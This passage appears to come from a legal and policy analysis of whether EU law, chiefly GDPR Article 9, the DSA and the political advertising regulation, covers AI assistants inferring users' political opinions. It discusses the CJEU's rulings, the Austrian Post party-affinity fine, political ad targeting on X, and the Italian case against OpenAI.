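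The reply is weak for X's recommender, because the system scores accounts by comparing whole lists of numbers, so a political direction in the lists normally affects the result. Removing that direction changed which accounts the reconstruction suggested. The distinction is more plausible for language models. Timoneda's results on guns fit it, as does the car advice that stayed the same when Tam pushed Llama left and right. But GPT-5's career suggestions show that a model can also use a trait it refuses to discuss, so an operator would have to test for use topic by topic. Outsiders can run such tests on the internal numbers of open models like Llama, but only the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have access to those models' internal numbers.

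## When an inference counts as sensitive data: the European Court's rulings

Whether the ban in Article 9 of the GDPR covers a saved note, a tailored answer or an unread pattern inside a model depends on how broadly the word "revealing" applies. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in Luxembourg has the final say on its meaning. It has interpreted the ban in disputes over search results, an unfiled form, a social network's advertising and a pharmacy's shop on Amazon, none of which involved a language model. In each case, a national court paused its proceedings and asked the CJEU a question about EU law. The CJEU answered the question and left the national court to decide the dispute by applying the answer to the facts.

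### An examiner's comments

Article 9 applies to a guess about someone only if the guess is personal data. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and asked to see his script. Ireland's Data Protection Commissioner took the view that exam scripts were not personal data, and the Irish Supreme Court referred the question to the European Court. In *Nowak* (C-434/16), decided in 2017, the Court held that Nowak's answers and the examiner's comments on them were both his personal data. Opinions and assessments can be personal data if their content, purpose or effect links them to a particular person. A stored note that a user "leans conservative" is likewise an assessment of that user, even if a model wrote it.

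### Search results

The CJEU's *GC v Google* (2019), usually called *GC and Others* (C-136/17), concerned the ban on processing sensitive data. Four people had asked Google to remove links from the search results for their names. One objected to a satirical photomontage of herself, as European Law Blog's *GC & others vs CNIL and Google* (2019) recounts. Another objected to reports about an investigation into a political party's funding. Google refused, and the French regulator, CNIL, declined to intervene. France's highest administrative court then asked the CJEU whether the ban applies to search engines.

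The Court held that the ban applies to search engines, but only within the operator's responsibilities, powers and capabilities. A search engine indexes pages in bulk without checking what is on them, so none could operate lawfully if the ban applied in full from the moment of indexing. According to a summary by 5RB, a London barristers' chambers, the full obligations begin only when someone asks the operator to remove a link. The operator must then weigh that person's rights against other people's interest in finding the page. The Court also thought it scarcely conceivable that a search engine would seek explicit consent from everyone before indexing pages about them.

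### A partner's name

Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published most of each declaration online. The man known as OT, who ran an environmental organisation that received public money, did not file one. When the commission found that he had broken the law, he sued, arguing partly that publication would invade his privacy and that of the people he had to name. The form asked for the name of a spouse, cohabitee or partner. It expressly excluded membership of political parties, but the court in Vilnius worried that the published details could still reveal someone's political views, union membership or sexual orientation.

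In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), the CJEU held that publishing the name of an official's partner counts as processing special category data. The name is not sensitive in itself, but readers can often tell from the two names whether the official lives with a man or a woman. The ruling applies even though readers have to infer the official's sexual orientation by "comparison or deduction".

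Part of the Court's reasoning concerned the wording of Article 9, which refers to data "revealing" political opinions, religion, ethnicity or union membership, but to data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation. The Court accepted that "revealing" fits indirect disclosure, while "concerning" seems to require a closer link. It still treated the two groups the same, because the GDPR defines health data as data that "reveal" someone's state of health, and because a narrow reading would undermine the strong protection the law is meant to provide.

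The Court's formal answer mentions only sexual orientation, because that was the deduction the Vilnius court had described. Political opinions are an easier case because the law covers data "revealing" them, and the Court thought that word naturally includes indirect disclosure. It needed a further argument only for sexual orientation. When it weighed the harm of publication, the Court also noted that many details together allow a particularly detailed picture of someone's private life. A long chat history contains enough details to allow such a picture too.

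### Visits to a party's website

Meta collected data about what Facebook users did on other websites, through cookies and embedded features such as the "Like" button, and linked the data to their accounts. In February 2019, Germany's Federal Cartel Office barred Meta from doing this without users' consent. Meta challenged the decision, and a court in Düsseldorf asked the European Court of Justice whether data about visits to gay dating sites, health sites and the websites of political parties counted as sensitive data.

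In July 2023, in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), the CJEU ruled that collecting, linking and using such data falls under Article 9 if the data can reveal a sensitive trait of the user or anyone else. Merely opening a page may be enough "in certain cases". The Court left the Düsseldorf judges to determine whether Meta's data revealed anything sensitive. The criticism in *The CJEU's Decision in Meta's Competition Case Part 2* that this offers little guidance has some merit. People visit a party's website to join it, but also to research a school essay or find out what their opponents want.

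The Court held, however, that the ban applies whether or not the revealed information is correct and whether or not the controller was trying to obtain it. The judges reasoned that processing sensitive data puts people's fundamental rights at such risk that Article 9 prohibits it regardless of its stated purpose. A company therefore cannot defend a political label by showing that it was wrong or that the company had not sought it.

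Under the same ruling, if a company collects sensitive and non-sensitive data together and cannot separate them at the time, the ban covers the whole batch even if only one item is sensitive, unless an exception applies. A chat history may well be such a batch, because a provider cannot know what the next message will contain.

The Court interpreted the exception for data "manifestly made public" strictly. The person must have intended, "explicitly and by a clear affirmative action", to make the data accessible to the general public. Visiting a website never meets this standard. Clicking a "Like" button meets it only if the user could choose who would see the click and knowingly chose an unlimited audience. If the site offers no such settings, the user must have been told that anyone with access to the site could see the data, and must have explicitly agreed to this. The exception also covers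 only what people publish about themselves, so it doesn't apply when someone reveals a brother's politics.

### One remark at a panel discussion

Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy activist, regularly received Facebook advertisements aimed at gay men. He had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion but never on his Facebook profile. According to *CJEU targeted advertising via Facebook*, Facebook had also linked him to a politician because he had things in common with users who had "liked" that politician. IRIS's *EUCJ judgement* lists political opinions among the data that Facebook used although he had never disclosed them on his profile. Of the Court's cases discussed here, this one comes closest to political inference, but the Austrian Supreme Court's question about sensitive data concerned his sexual orientation.

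Advocate General Rantos (2024), an independent adviser whose opinions do not bind the Court, considered in *Maximilian Schrems v Meta Platforms Ireland Limited* that Schrems might have manifestly made his sexual orientation public by speaking about it to an open audience in full awareness. The Court left that question to the Austrian judges. It held in *Maximilian Schrems v Meta Platforms Ireland Ltd* (2024), C-446/21, that the remark did not in any case permit Facebook to analyse other data about his sexual orientation, obtained outside the platform, to personalise advertising. Similarly, if a woman announces her party in a newspaper interview, an assistant's provider may perhaps process that statement, but the interview does not permit it to search her private chats for further signs of her politics.

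noyb's *CJEU* (2024), from the organisation Schrems founded, describes the ruling as confining published data to the purposes for which the person published them. That goes somewhat beyond the holding, which concerned the other data.

SCL's *Court of Justice rules in another case brought by Max Schrems* (2024) reports that the court also ruled that a social network may not base targeted advertising on all the personal data it has obtained, without limits on time or type. This follows from the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, under which a controller may process only the data its purpose requires. The principle also covers data that isn't sensitive, so it could restrict an assistant that draws on years of chats even if none of them reveals anything political. But the ruling was about advertising, and a provider would argue that its assistant needs those chats to give users relevant answers.

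### Medicines without a prescription

On the same day, 4 October 2024, the CJEU (2024) decided *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23). A German pharmacist had been using Amazon to sell non-prescription medicines that only pharmacies may sell. Customers entered their name, delivery address and details of the product. A rival pharmacist sued to stop the sales until customers could give prior consent to the processing of their health data. Germany's Federal Court of Justice was unsure whether this information counted as health data, since people also buy such medicines for others.

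The Advocate General in that case had advised that they were not, because such orders support only hypothetical or imprecise conclusions about the buyer's health. The Court disagreed, as Bird & Bird's *Feeling unwell after the CJEU's Lindenapotheke decision* points out. The Court held that an order links an identifiable person to a medicine and its uses, and that this is enough even if there is only "a certain degree of probability" that the medicine is for the customer. If the medicine is for someone else, the order may reveal information about that person's health instead, for example when the parcel goes to another address.

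The ruling also held that the GDPR does not prevent national law from letting competitors sue a company over data protection breaches as unfair commercial practices. In a country with such a law, a company offering an AI assistant could sue to stop a competitor from inferring users' political opinions, even if no user had complained.

Lawyers could cite the phrase about probability to argue that a statistical guess is sensitive data, but the uncertainty in *Lindenapotheke* was of a different kind. The judges knew what the medicine was for, but not who would take it. It is clear that the man who asked about towing a horse trailer owns the truck, but not whether the truck indicates anything about his vote. In *OT* and *Meta*, too, most people would recognise the link between the data and the trait. None of these rulings concerned a trait that a machine infers from many weak cues, each of which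 would mean little to a human reader.

### A stated party and a saved note

Under the rulings taken together, personal data fall under Article 9 if someone could deduce a political opinion from them with some probability. The deduction need not be correct, and the controller need not have wanted it. The Court has not specified how probable the deduction must be, and it has not ruled on a case in which a deduction was possible but was never made or used.

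When a user tells an assistant that she votes Green, no inference is needed to learn her political opinion. The provider processes the message by storing it and running a model on it, so Article 9 clearly applies.

Finding an exception is harder. She volunteered the information, but that is not explicit consent, which the CJEU described in *Lindenapotheke* as agreement to particular operations whose characteristics and purposes the controller has explained accurately, comprehensively and in easily understood terms. She has not manifestly made the information public either, because she wrote it in a private chat. If she later posted the chat through a link she knew anyone could open, that exception might cover what she posted about herself, but not the rest of her history.

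The answer is nearly as settled if the assistant saves a note reading "supports gun control". The Court has not defined "political opinion" in these rulings, and a provider could argue that a view on one issue is not a political allegiance. But Article 9 protects opinions as well as party membership, and whether civilians should own guns is ordinarily considered a political question. If the user stated the view, the note repeats sensitive data. If the model only guessed it, the note is an assessment of the user, as in *Nowak*, and under *Meta* it doesn't matter whether the guess is right.

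A user who types "remember that I support gun control" comes closer to explicit consent, though she may not know that the note will affect answers about other subjects. Such requests are rare. A separate switch for sensitive topics, such as the one Anthropic offers in Claude, is a better basis for consent if the company explains what it will do with the notes. The exception for published data helps very little, because a model's guess is not something the user has published. Even if she has announced the same view online, *Schrems* is an obstacle to treating that as permission to extract it from her chats.

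Notes can also reveal the politics of third parties, as when a user complains about his sister's campaigning for a far-right party and the assistant records it. He cannot consent on her behalf, and a provider would have trouble asking for her consent.

A note that reads "drives a pickup, organises church suppers" is less certain to count as political data. It probably reveals a religious belief, which Article 9 also covers, so the provider needs an exception anyway. Whether it reveals a political opinion depends on how probable the Court would require the inference to be.

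### Tailored answers and unread patterns

An assistant may also adapt an answer to a user's politics without recording anything, for instance by giving the man with the horse trailer a conservative slant on a tax proposal. This still counts as processing, because processing includes using data. Under *Meta*, it also doesn't matter whether anyone at the company intended the effect.

The provider's best argument is that no political information was involved. The model may have adapted to a rural churchgoer, and its answer merely resembles what a conservative would want. This argument is serious when it concerns a single answer. It is weaker if tests show that answers follow users' politics across many subjects and cues, because a system that sorts people by political leaning is good evidence that their data can reveal that leaning. Article 9 probably covers such consistent tailoring, but the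 point is arguable and no ruling discussed here decides it.

In *Meta*, the CJEU noted that the controller bears the burden of showing that it processes data lawfully, fairly and transparently. But someone would still have to show a court that the tailoring happens, and the evidence for that varies by system and topic.

A provider could ask for explicit consent, but a general agreement to "personalised answers" would probably not meet the standard in *Lindenapotheke*, because it doesn't tell users that the assistant may adapt to their presumed politics. A provider that doesn't know whether its model does this cannot describe it accurately. The exception for data that a person has manifestly made public does not apply, because the man has not published his messages. The Court read that exception strictly in *Meta*, so public photographs of his truck would probably not change this.

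The most disputed case is one where a probe could read the man's leaning from the model's internal numbers, but no answer, note or label depends on it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti argue that Article 9 covers this, and the Court's wording gives them a good deal of support, since data need only be capable of revealing an opinion and the controller's aim is irrelevant. But in the Court's own cases, the controller did more than compute the data: the Lithuanian commission published names, Meta linked visits to accounts for advertising, and the pharmacist filled orders.

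The internal numbers also probably add little to the legal question, since the model computes them from the man's messages. If his chats can reveal his politics, the provider already needs an exception to store them, whether or not a probe exists. A probe is therefore most useful as evidence of what the chats can reveal.

That evidence could create legal difficulties for providers. The Court's phrase "intellectual operation" suggests a person thinking, but its reasoning does not exclude a machine that makes the same inference more accurately. In the study by Lee and colleagues, GPT-4o guessed users' politics much more accurately from many posts than from one. A question about a trailer might therefore fall under Article 9 only when it is part of two years of chats.

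Consent has little practical meaning for unread patterns. A provider could tell users that its model may form internal patterns that correlate with their politics, but users would still not know what they were agreeing to. People also don't make such patterns public, since they don't know the patterns exist.

### If almost anything can reveal something

Many lawyers find this case law too broad. A surname can suggest ethnicity, a delivery of kosher food can suggest religion, and a home address can indicate how its occupants vote. Read literally and combined with the rule on mixed batches, the case law would require ordinary services such as email, maps and grocery deliveries to rely on an exception under Article 9, which for most of them would mean asking every customer for explicit consent. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* called *OT* a very broad interpretation that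 would probably have a significant impact on organisations. After *Lindenapotheke*, the commentary *GDPR Meets Unfair Competition Law* asked what limits, if any, sensitive data still has as a category.

One possible limit is that Article 9 applies only if a controller processes data in order to learn or use a sensitive trait. This reading has some support in the GDPR's preamble, which says that photographs are not systematically special category data, although most portraits show something about a person's ethnicity. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, took a similar position in its guidelines on video surveillance. Under those guidelines, footage of someone in a wheelchair is not in itself sensitive, but Article 9 applies if someone processes footage to deduce sensitive facts, such as the political opinions of people filmed at an event.

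This reading fails as a test of what the controller intended, because the Court held in both *Meta* and *Lindenapotheke* that the controller's aim is irrelevant. The Court had good reason, since a company could otherwise build a system that sorts people by politics and escape the ban by never looking at the result.

A better version considers what the system does with the data, regardless of what its makers intended. A courier's software handles addresses in left-wing and right-wing districts the same way, so on this view an address reveals nothing political when the courier uses it. An assistant whose answers vary with users' presumed politics would be covered even if nobody had planned it. This reading would keep ordinary services lawful and exclude patterns that nothing uses, while still covering saved notes and tailored answers. It fits the outcomes of the cases fairly well, but the Court's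 wording is a difficulty, because the Court asked what data can reveal, not what anyone does with them. In *Lindenapotheke*, it treated customers' orders as sensitive data even though the pharmacist only filled them.

Others stress context. Andre Walter, a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, concluded from *OT* that organisations must consider the full context before they disclose data. A fact may reveal much more when its holder can combine it with others. The Court left room for this in *Meta*, where it told the judges in Düsseldorf to check whether the data "actually allow" a sensitive trait to be revealed, alone or linked to Facebook accounts. A test based on context would help a florist who keeps a list of addresses much more than the provider of an assistant, which holds long, candid conversations and has one of the best available tools for drawing conclusions from them.

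In *GC and Others*, the Court adapted the ban to what a search engine can realistically do. An AI assistant's provider would have to do more under the same standard, because it has far more control over the processing. Google was linking to pages that other people had published, whereas the provider collects the messages itself and decides what its memory feature will keep. Providers might still prefer to rely on the ruling, since they too receive sensitive material without asking for it and cannot inspect every message in advance.

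A ruling from December 2025 suggests that the Court may not extend the leniency of *GC and Others* very far. In *Russmedia* (C-492/23), someone had posted a false advertisement on a Romanian classified-ads site that presented a woman as offering sexual services. The Court held that the site's operator must identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them, whereas a search engine may wait for a complaint. The operator must refuse such advertisements unless the advertiser is the person concerned, or can show that the person explicitly consented or that another exception applies. This duty may not carry over to assistants, because publication on the open web exposes people far more than a private answer does.

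Lawmakers could also settle the matter by limiting the ban to data that "directly reveal" a sensitive trait. That would protect the courier and the florist, but it would probably also let an assistant infer a user's political opinions from the truck and the church suppers.

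## Party-affinity scores and political ad targeting: the Austrian Post and X cases

The CJEU has not ruled on party preferences that a computer inferred from weak cues, but Austrian courts have. Österreichische Post, the Austrian postal company, estimated how receptive about 2.2 million people were to advertising from particular parties, and litigation over these scores lasted until June 2026.

### How Austrian Post scored people

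Besides delivering mail, Austrian Post is licensed to trade in addresses for direct marketing. It supplied advertisers with people's names, addresses and dates of birth, and from 2017 it worked on adding a "party affinity" to this data. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof, Austria's highest administrative court, describes the method in *TE Vwgh Erkenntnis 2021/12/14 Ro 2021/04/0007* (2021).

Polling firms asked people anonymously about their age, education, income, place of residence and interest in election advertising. Austrian Post then formed marketing groups from the demographic details and places of residence. Using the surveys and regional election results, it calculated how likely the members of each group were to be interested in each party's advertising. It then assigned named people to the groups and gave each person their group's scores. A person's record could contain a rating of "very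 low", "low", "high" or "very high" for each of five parties.

Suppose, with invented figures, that pollsters surveyed 200 women over 60 with vocational training in one rural district and found 80 interested in a certain party's advertising. Post would then assign a value of 40% to every woman in that demographic group. If it counted 40% as "high", it would store "high" next to the names of thousands of women it had never asked, and the label would be wrong for most of them.

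In January 2019, the investigative website Addendum revealed that Post was selling customer data (DW, *Austrian Post hit with fine for selling data*, 2019). The Austrian data protection authority opened an inquiry the same month. In February, it ordered Post to stop processing party affinities and to delete them.

### "Only a statistic"

Post argued that the scores were not personal data. The most detailed account of its argument is in the Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *TE Bvwg Erkenntnis 2021/5/20 W214 2226350-1* (2021), a Federal Administrative Court judgment on one woman's complaint. According to Post, a score described the average of a marketing group, which the company merely attached to a person. If the woman moved house, her score could change even though her views had not. Post compared the scores to election analyses, which also let anyone guess how a man under 44 probably votes. It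 added that nobody could correct such a score, because it was not a statement about the individual that could be true or false.

Post argued that even if the scores were personal data, they did not reveal a political opinion. It said they estimated interest in advertising, and that a person can read a party's leaflet without sharing its views. Post also relied on the wording of Article 9, arguing that an opinion can "emerge" only from something the person has done, whereas these scores came from surveys of other people.

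The authority answered the first argument by noting that Post stored the woman's scores in her record and had disclosed them when she asked for a copy of her personal data. The scores could hardly help advertisers choose whom to contact unless they related to particular people.

In December 2021, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof rejected Post's position. It held that Post had deliberately linked each probability to a name, whereas an election analysis contains no statement about any identified person. Citing *Nowak*, the court treated each linked probability as an assessment of the person named, whether or not it was accurate.

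The Verwaltungsgerichtshof adopted the reasoning on political opinion of Austria's Supreme Court, which had ruled on the same scores in a private lawsuit. The Supreme Court had reasoned that Article 9 exists partly to protect people from discrimination, and that people can be discriminated against for opinions others only suppose they hold. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof added that data can reveal a sensitive trait indirectly, provided an average, objective observer could recognise it. Low scores also counted as data on political opinion, because aversion or indifference to a party is a political attitude too. The court considered these points so clear that it did not need to ask the CJEU.

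This reasoning is persuasive for the scores Post stored. Its weakest step is inferring political opinion from interest in advertising, since a "high" for one party alone might mean little. But Post rated each person for five parties, and someone with a "very high" for one and a "very low" for the others looks like a supporter to anyone who buys the list. Post also sold the data to parties contesting elections, which wanted it to identify likely supporters.

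The Supreme Court accepted, however, that data do not become sensitive merely because someone could draw vague conclusions from them about a person's politics. It also stressed that the case concerned the finished scores, not the addresses and other ordinary details used to produce them. It left open whether using such details to estimate someone's politics is itself unlawful.

### From 18 million euros to 13 million

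In October 2019, the authority fined Post 18 million euros, mainly over the party affinities. The EDPB's *Administrative criminal proceedings of the Austrian data protection authority against Österreichische Post* (2019) reports that the fine also covered Post's use of data on how often people received parcels and moved house. Post challenged the fine separately from the order to stop.

On 26 November 2020, the Federal Administrative Court upheld the order but annulled the fine on procedural grounds, because Austrian case law required the authority to name the individual whose conduct it was attributing to the company. The authority appealed. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof paused the appeal because a Berlin court had already put the same question to the CJEU (*TE Vwgh Beschluss 2022/2/24 Ra 2020/04/0187*, 2022). In December 2023, the CJEU answered in *Deutsche Wohnen* (C-807/21) that a regulator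 can fine a company without identifying a responsible person, as long as the company acted intentionally or negligently.

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof then sent the case back. GRC Report's *Austrian High Court Upholds €13 Million GDPR Fine Over Political Profiling* describes the later stages:

| Date | Decision | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | Data protection authority fines Post | €18 million |
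| November 2020 | Federal Administrative Court annuls the fine | None |
| December 2024 | Federal Administrative Court decides again | €16 million |
| June 2026 | Verwaltungsgerichtshof gives the final ruling | €13 million |

Post's data protection manager and data protection officer had reviewed the scores and concluded that they were not personal data, so they never examined whether Article 9 applied. In *RS Vwgh 2026/6/24 Ro 2025/04/0007* (2026), the Verwaltungsgerichtshof held that this was still gross negligence, but that the review counted in Post's favour when the fine was set. A company therefore takes a considerable risk if it decides early that a statistical guess falls outside the GDPR.

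### Compensation for a party label

In the private lawsuit, a man sought 1,000 euros from Post for marking him as a target for advertising by the FPÖ, Austria's far-right Freedom Party. He said the label had upset him and made him feel exposed. The Supreme Court had already found the processing unlawful without his explicit consent. It then asked the CJEU whether he could also claim compensation, given that Post had not passed his score on to anyone.

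The CJEU ruled in May 2023 that an infringement of the GDPR does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation, according to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-300/21* (2023). The law firm CMS lists three conditions for compensation: a breach, damage, and a causal link between them. The damage can be non-material, such as distress, and doesn't have to reach any threshold of seriousness. National courts decide how much to award.

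The ruling leaves people with a small claim for compensation that may be hard to prove. Someone who discovers that an assistant has recorded the wrong party for them must show that the error harmed them, though minor distress can be enough. Small awards could still add up for a company. If all 2.2 million people had proved damage worth 100 euros each, Austrian Post would have owed 220 million euros, about 17 times the final fine. But most of them probably never knew they had a score, and few could have shown it harmed them.

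### The Commission's campaign on X

An advertiser can target people by their politics without seeing a party-affinity score. In 2023, the European Commission ran advertisements on X for its proposed regulation against child sexual abuse material, which opponents call "chat control" because it could require services to scan private messages. The trade site PPC Land reports that the Commission targeted Dutch-speaking users in the Netherlands and excluded people who had interacted with keywords including "brexit", "Marine Le Pen", "Alternative für Deutschland" and religious terms. X showed the advertisements more than 600,000 times.

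Schrems's organisation noyb complained in November 2023 to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. Those institutions follow a separate data protection regulation, which contains a ban that mirrors Article 9. On 13 December 2024, the EDPS found the processing unlawful and reprimanded the Commission, according to the case history in noyb's *C073-01 European Commission*.

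The Commission had relied on its right of initiative, which is its power to propose EU laws. The EDPS replied that the Commission had not shown that it needed to use sensitive data to target people in order to exercise that power. The users had not given explicit consent either. The EDPS also treated the Commission as a controller, although X held the data and matched users to the keywords. An advertiser that picks political criteria from a menu can therefore be liable for the platform's processing.

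noyb argues that the only purpose of excluding "brexit" was to remove people who sympathised with Brexit. That is plausible as an account of what the Commission intended. The keyword is a crude proxy, because people who regret Brexit talk about it too, but inaccuracy is no defence.

### What advertisers could select on X

Other advertisers used similar keywords. *When Personal Becomes Profitable* (2025), by the European non-profit AI Forensics, examines advertisements that major companies and institutions ran on X between September 2023 and May 2025. Researchers exported the advertisements from X's public archive, which shows the keywords used to target each one. They then checked the targeting options by hand for terms that could reveal special category data, such as politicians' names and illnesses.

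The oil company TotalEnergies had excluded people interested in Green politicians and environmental activists. CDT Europe's *Suspected Violations by 𝕏 of Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act* (2025), a joint statement with eight other groups, adds that the fashion retailer Shein targeted users who had engaged with keywords on French politics. McDonald's excluded users who had engaged with keywords related to its own trade union, and Brussels Signal, a media company with ties to right-wing parties, targeted those who had engaged with keywords about far-right parties and politicians.

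X refused to give AI Forensics automated access to the archive, so the study covers only a small selection of advertisers and can't show how common the practice is. It also can't show how accurately X sorted its users, because the keywords only record what advertisers asked for. Still, the examples of TotalEnergies, a fuel company, and Shein, a clothing retailer, show that political targeting is not confined to political advertisements.

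CADE's *Civil society groups file DSA complaint against X* reports that the nine groups filed a complaint in July 2025 with the authorities responsible for the Digital Services Act (DSA) in France, Germany and the Netherlands. The Commission had been investigating X under the same law since December 2023, according to Euronews (2025). In December 2025, the Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly for defects in X's advertising archive, but did not decide whether X had used sensitive data for targeting. No authority appears to have published a ruling on that question. In 2023, noyb also filed a complaint against X with the Dutch data protection authority over the Commission's campaign.

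### Two bans on political targeting

The groups' complaint relies on Article 26(3) of the DSA, the EU's law on online intermediaries such as social networks and marketplaces. The article bars online platforms from showing people advertisements based on profiling that uses special category data. Unlike Article 9 of the GDPR, it has no exception for explicit consent. X would therefore break the rule if it chose a user's advertisements based on their presumed party, even if the user had agreed.

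X could argue that engagement with a keyword shows interest in a subject, not a political opinion. Austrian Post made a similar argument about interest in advertising, and it failed. The CJEU's ruling in *Meta* also makes this defence difficult, because data need only be capable of revealing an opinion.

Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. It covers messages by or for political actors, unless they are purely private or commercial, and messages designed to influence an election, a referendum, voting behaviour or a legislative process. The Commission's campaign for its own proposal would probably qualify. Under Article 18, anyone who uses personal data to target an online political advertisement must have collected the data from the person concerned and obtained that person's explicit consent specifically for political advertising. The targeting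 must also not involve profiling with special category data. These conditions apply whether the targeting selects people or excludes them.

An anti-tax party could thus ask visitors to its website for their postcodes and for permission to use them in political advertising, and then advertise to those in a certain town, but it could not have a platform pick out the visitors who seem conservative. Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU in 2025 rather than work under the new rules. A bill submitted to the Austrian Parliament in 2026 would make the data protection authority that fined Post partly responsible for supervising political targeting.

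### Advertisements inside a chatbot

Anthropic said in February 2026 that its assistant Claude would remain free of advertisements. OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT that month, for adults in the United States on its free and cheapest paid plans. It said it would not place them near sensitive topics such as health or politics, or sell users' data to advertisers. But ChatGPT could match advertisements to a user's past chats as well as to the current conversation.

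OpenAI's rule about politics concerns the topic of the conversation beside an advertisement. It would keep an energy company's advertisement away from a discussion of carbon taxes. It would not, by itself, stop the system from showing that advertisement to the man with the horse trailer on the basis of older chats that suggest he is conservative.

Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, though not initially in the EU or the United Kingdom. It said it would exclude conversations about political views, religion or health. This rule is stricter than OpenAI's because it limits which chats can influence later advertisements. But it also depends on the topic of the conversation, and the man has never talked about politics.

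In the EU, whether the ban in Article 26(3) of the DSA applies depends largely on where the advertisement appears. The DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores information and disseminates it to the public at a user's request. Facebook does this, so Article 26(3) would apply to advertisements there even if the guess about a user's politics came from a private chat with Meta AI. A stand-alone assistant answers one person in private, so the ban probably does not cover advertisements in its ordinary chats, although it might cover a feature for publishing content. Classifying the assistant as a search engine would not bring it under the ban, which applies only to online platforms. Grok is harder to classify because people can use it within X.

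The political advertising regulation does not depend on the type of service. This gives the following results for advertisements chosen by a user's inferred politics:

| Advertisement | Article 26(3) DSA | Regulation 2024/900 |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel company, on a social network | Banned | Not covered |
| Political party, on a social network | Banned | Banned |
| Fuel company, in a stand-alone chatbot | Probably not covered | Not covered |
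| Political party, in a stand-alone chatbot | Probably not covered | Banned |

The fuel company's advertisement in a chatbot still has to comply with the GDPR, so the provider would need explicit consent to select it based on the user's political opinions. Consent would allow such targeting in a chatbot but not on a social network, a gap that is hard to justify because people often tell an assistant things they would never post. An advertisement matched only to the current question about towing would raise less concern, because the system would not need to infer the man's politics to suggest a trailer hitch.

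Neither law covers an assistant's own answer if nobody has paid for it and it does not promote a political campaign. For example, if ChatGPT slants its explanation of a tax proposal toward conservative views, the explanation is not an advertisement, however closely it matches the user's presumed views.

### From a postal record to a model's guess

If an assistant's provider stores "probably conservative" in a user's account, it links a probability about political opinion to an identifiable person. That note resembles Post's scores in every respect that mattered to the Austrian courts, so Post's defence should fail for the provider too. A language model's guess is arguably more personal than Post's, because it draws on what the user wrote, not just on the average for people of her age and district.

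The Post case is a weaker precedent when a language model adapts its answers to a user's politics but stores nothing. Post included some people in political mailings and left others out, and the courts regarded this difference in treatment as evidence that the scores concerned those people. Users who get tailored answers are also treated differently. But the woman who complained about Post could request her record and read her scores, whereas a user who receives slanted answers may find no mention of politics in her data.

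Unread patterns inside a model are even less like the scores in the Austrian Post case. An average observer could understand "very high" next to a party's name, but could not interpret 4,096 numbers from a layer of Llama. The Supreme Court's distinction between finished scores and the ordinary details used to produce them also favours the provider. But the Austrian rulings date from 2021, before the CJEU decided *OT*, *Meta* and *Lindenapotheke*, in which it gave less weight to whether anyone had drawn the conclusion.

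Fault would also be harder to establish against the provider of an AI assistant. Austrian Post commissioned surveys, designed the scores and sold them, so the only real dispute was how careless it had been in judging their legal status. An assistant's provider may never have decided to infer anyone's politics. To fine it, a regulator would have to show at least negligence, for example that the provider had seen evidence of answers being tailored to users' politics and failed to test its own system.

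## How regulators and courts have treated AI assistants

Journalists exposed Austrian Post's party-affinity scores because the company was selling them. The best-known European case against an AI assistant also began with a visible problem, the ChatGPT data leak of March 2023, but soon focused on how OpenAI had trained its models. Most of the main decisions since then have also been about training. Some deal with political opinions and other sensitive data, but none settles whether an assistant may infer its own user's politics.

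### Italy's fine against OpenAI

A leak let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, according to PPC Land. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban in April 2023 on conditions that included an information campaign in the Italian media. In December 2024, it announced a 15 million euro fine and ordered a six-month campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

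OpenAI challenged the decision before the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026). According to the judgment, the Garante found that OpenAI had not reported the leak to it and had not shown that it identified a legal basis for training before training began. The Garante also found that OpenAI's privacy policy gave people too little information, that OpenAI had no system for checking users' ages, and that it had not run the campaign ordered in 2023.

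These findings concern training data, security, transparency and children. The Garante did not find a breach of Article 9, although a conversation's title can easily reveal a political opinion. Its findings also do not cover memory or inferences about users. OpenAI announced ChatGPT's memory feature in February 2024, a few weeks after the Garante brought its charges.

OpenAI disputed every finding and the size of the fine. It argued, for instance, that the Garante had not properly explained why the GDPR applied to the company from the day ChatGPT launched. But it won on its first argument, about which country's authority could decide the case.

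Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that processes data across borders deals with one lead authority, in the country where it has its main or only EU establishment. The Irish authority formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as such an establishment on 15 February 2024. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, replied that the infringements it had punished were complete before that date, and that it had sent the Irish authority its files on those that continued.

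The court disagreed with the Garante. It followed a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), under which a pending case moves to the lead authority if the company acquires an EU establishment before the final decision. The Garante had issued its decision more than eight months after the case should have moved. Under the Garante's distinction, judges would also have had to establish whether each infringement had ended in order to know which authority was entitled to investigate it. On 18 March 2026, the court annulled the whole decision without considering OpenAI's other arguments.

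Lawyers on OpenAI's side present the Italian court's ruling as a clear victory, as in Wilson Sonsini's *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026). According to PPC Land, the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga stress that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. Both are right, because the ruling offers no guidance on training or sensitive data but makes it harder for authorities outside Ireland to act against a provider whose European base is there. Those authorities can still take urgent provisional measures, or handle a case that substantially affects people only in their own country.

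### What the European Data Protection Board left open

Several national authorities were investigating ChatGPT at once before Ireland took the lead. An EDPB task force coordinated them and published their preliminary views in May 2024 in its *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce*. The task force took the view that a provider processing sensitive data needs an Article 9 exception as well as an ordinary legal basis, and that people have not "manifestly made public" their data merely because anyone can access it.

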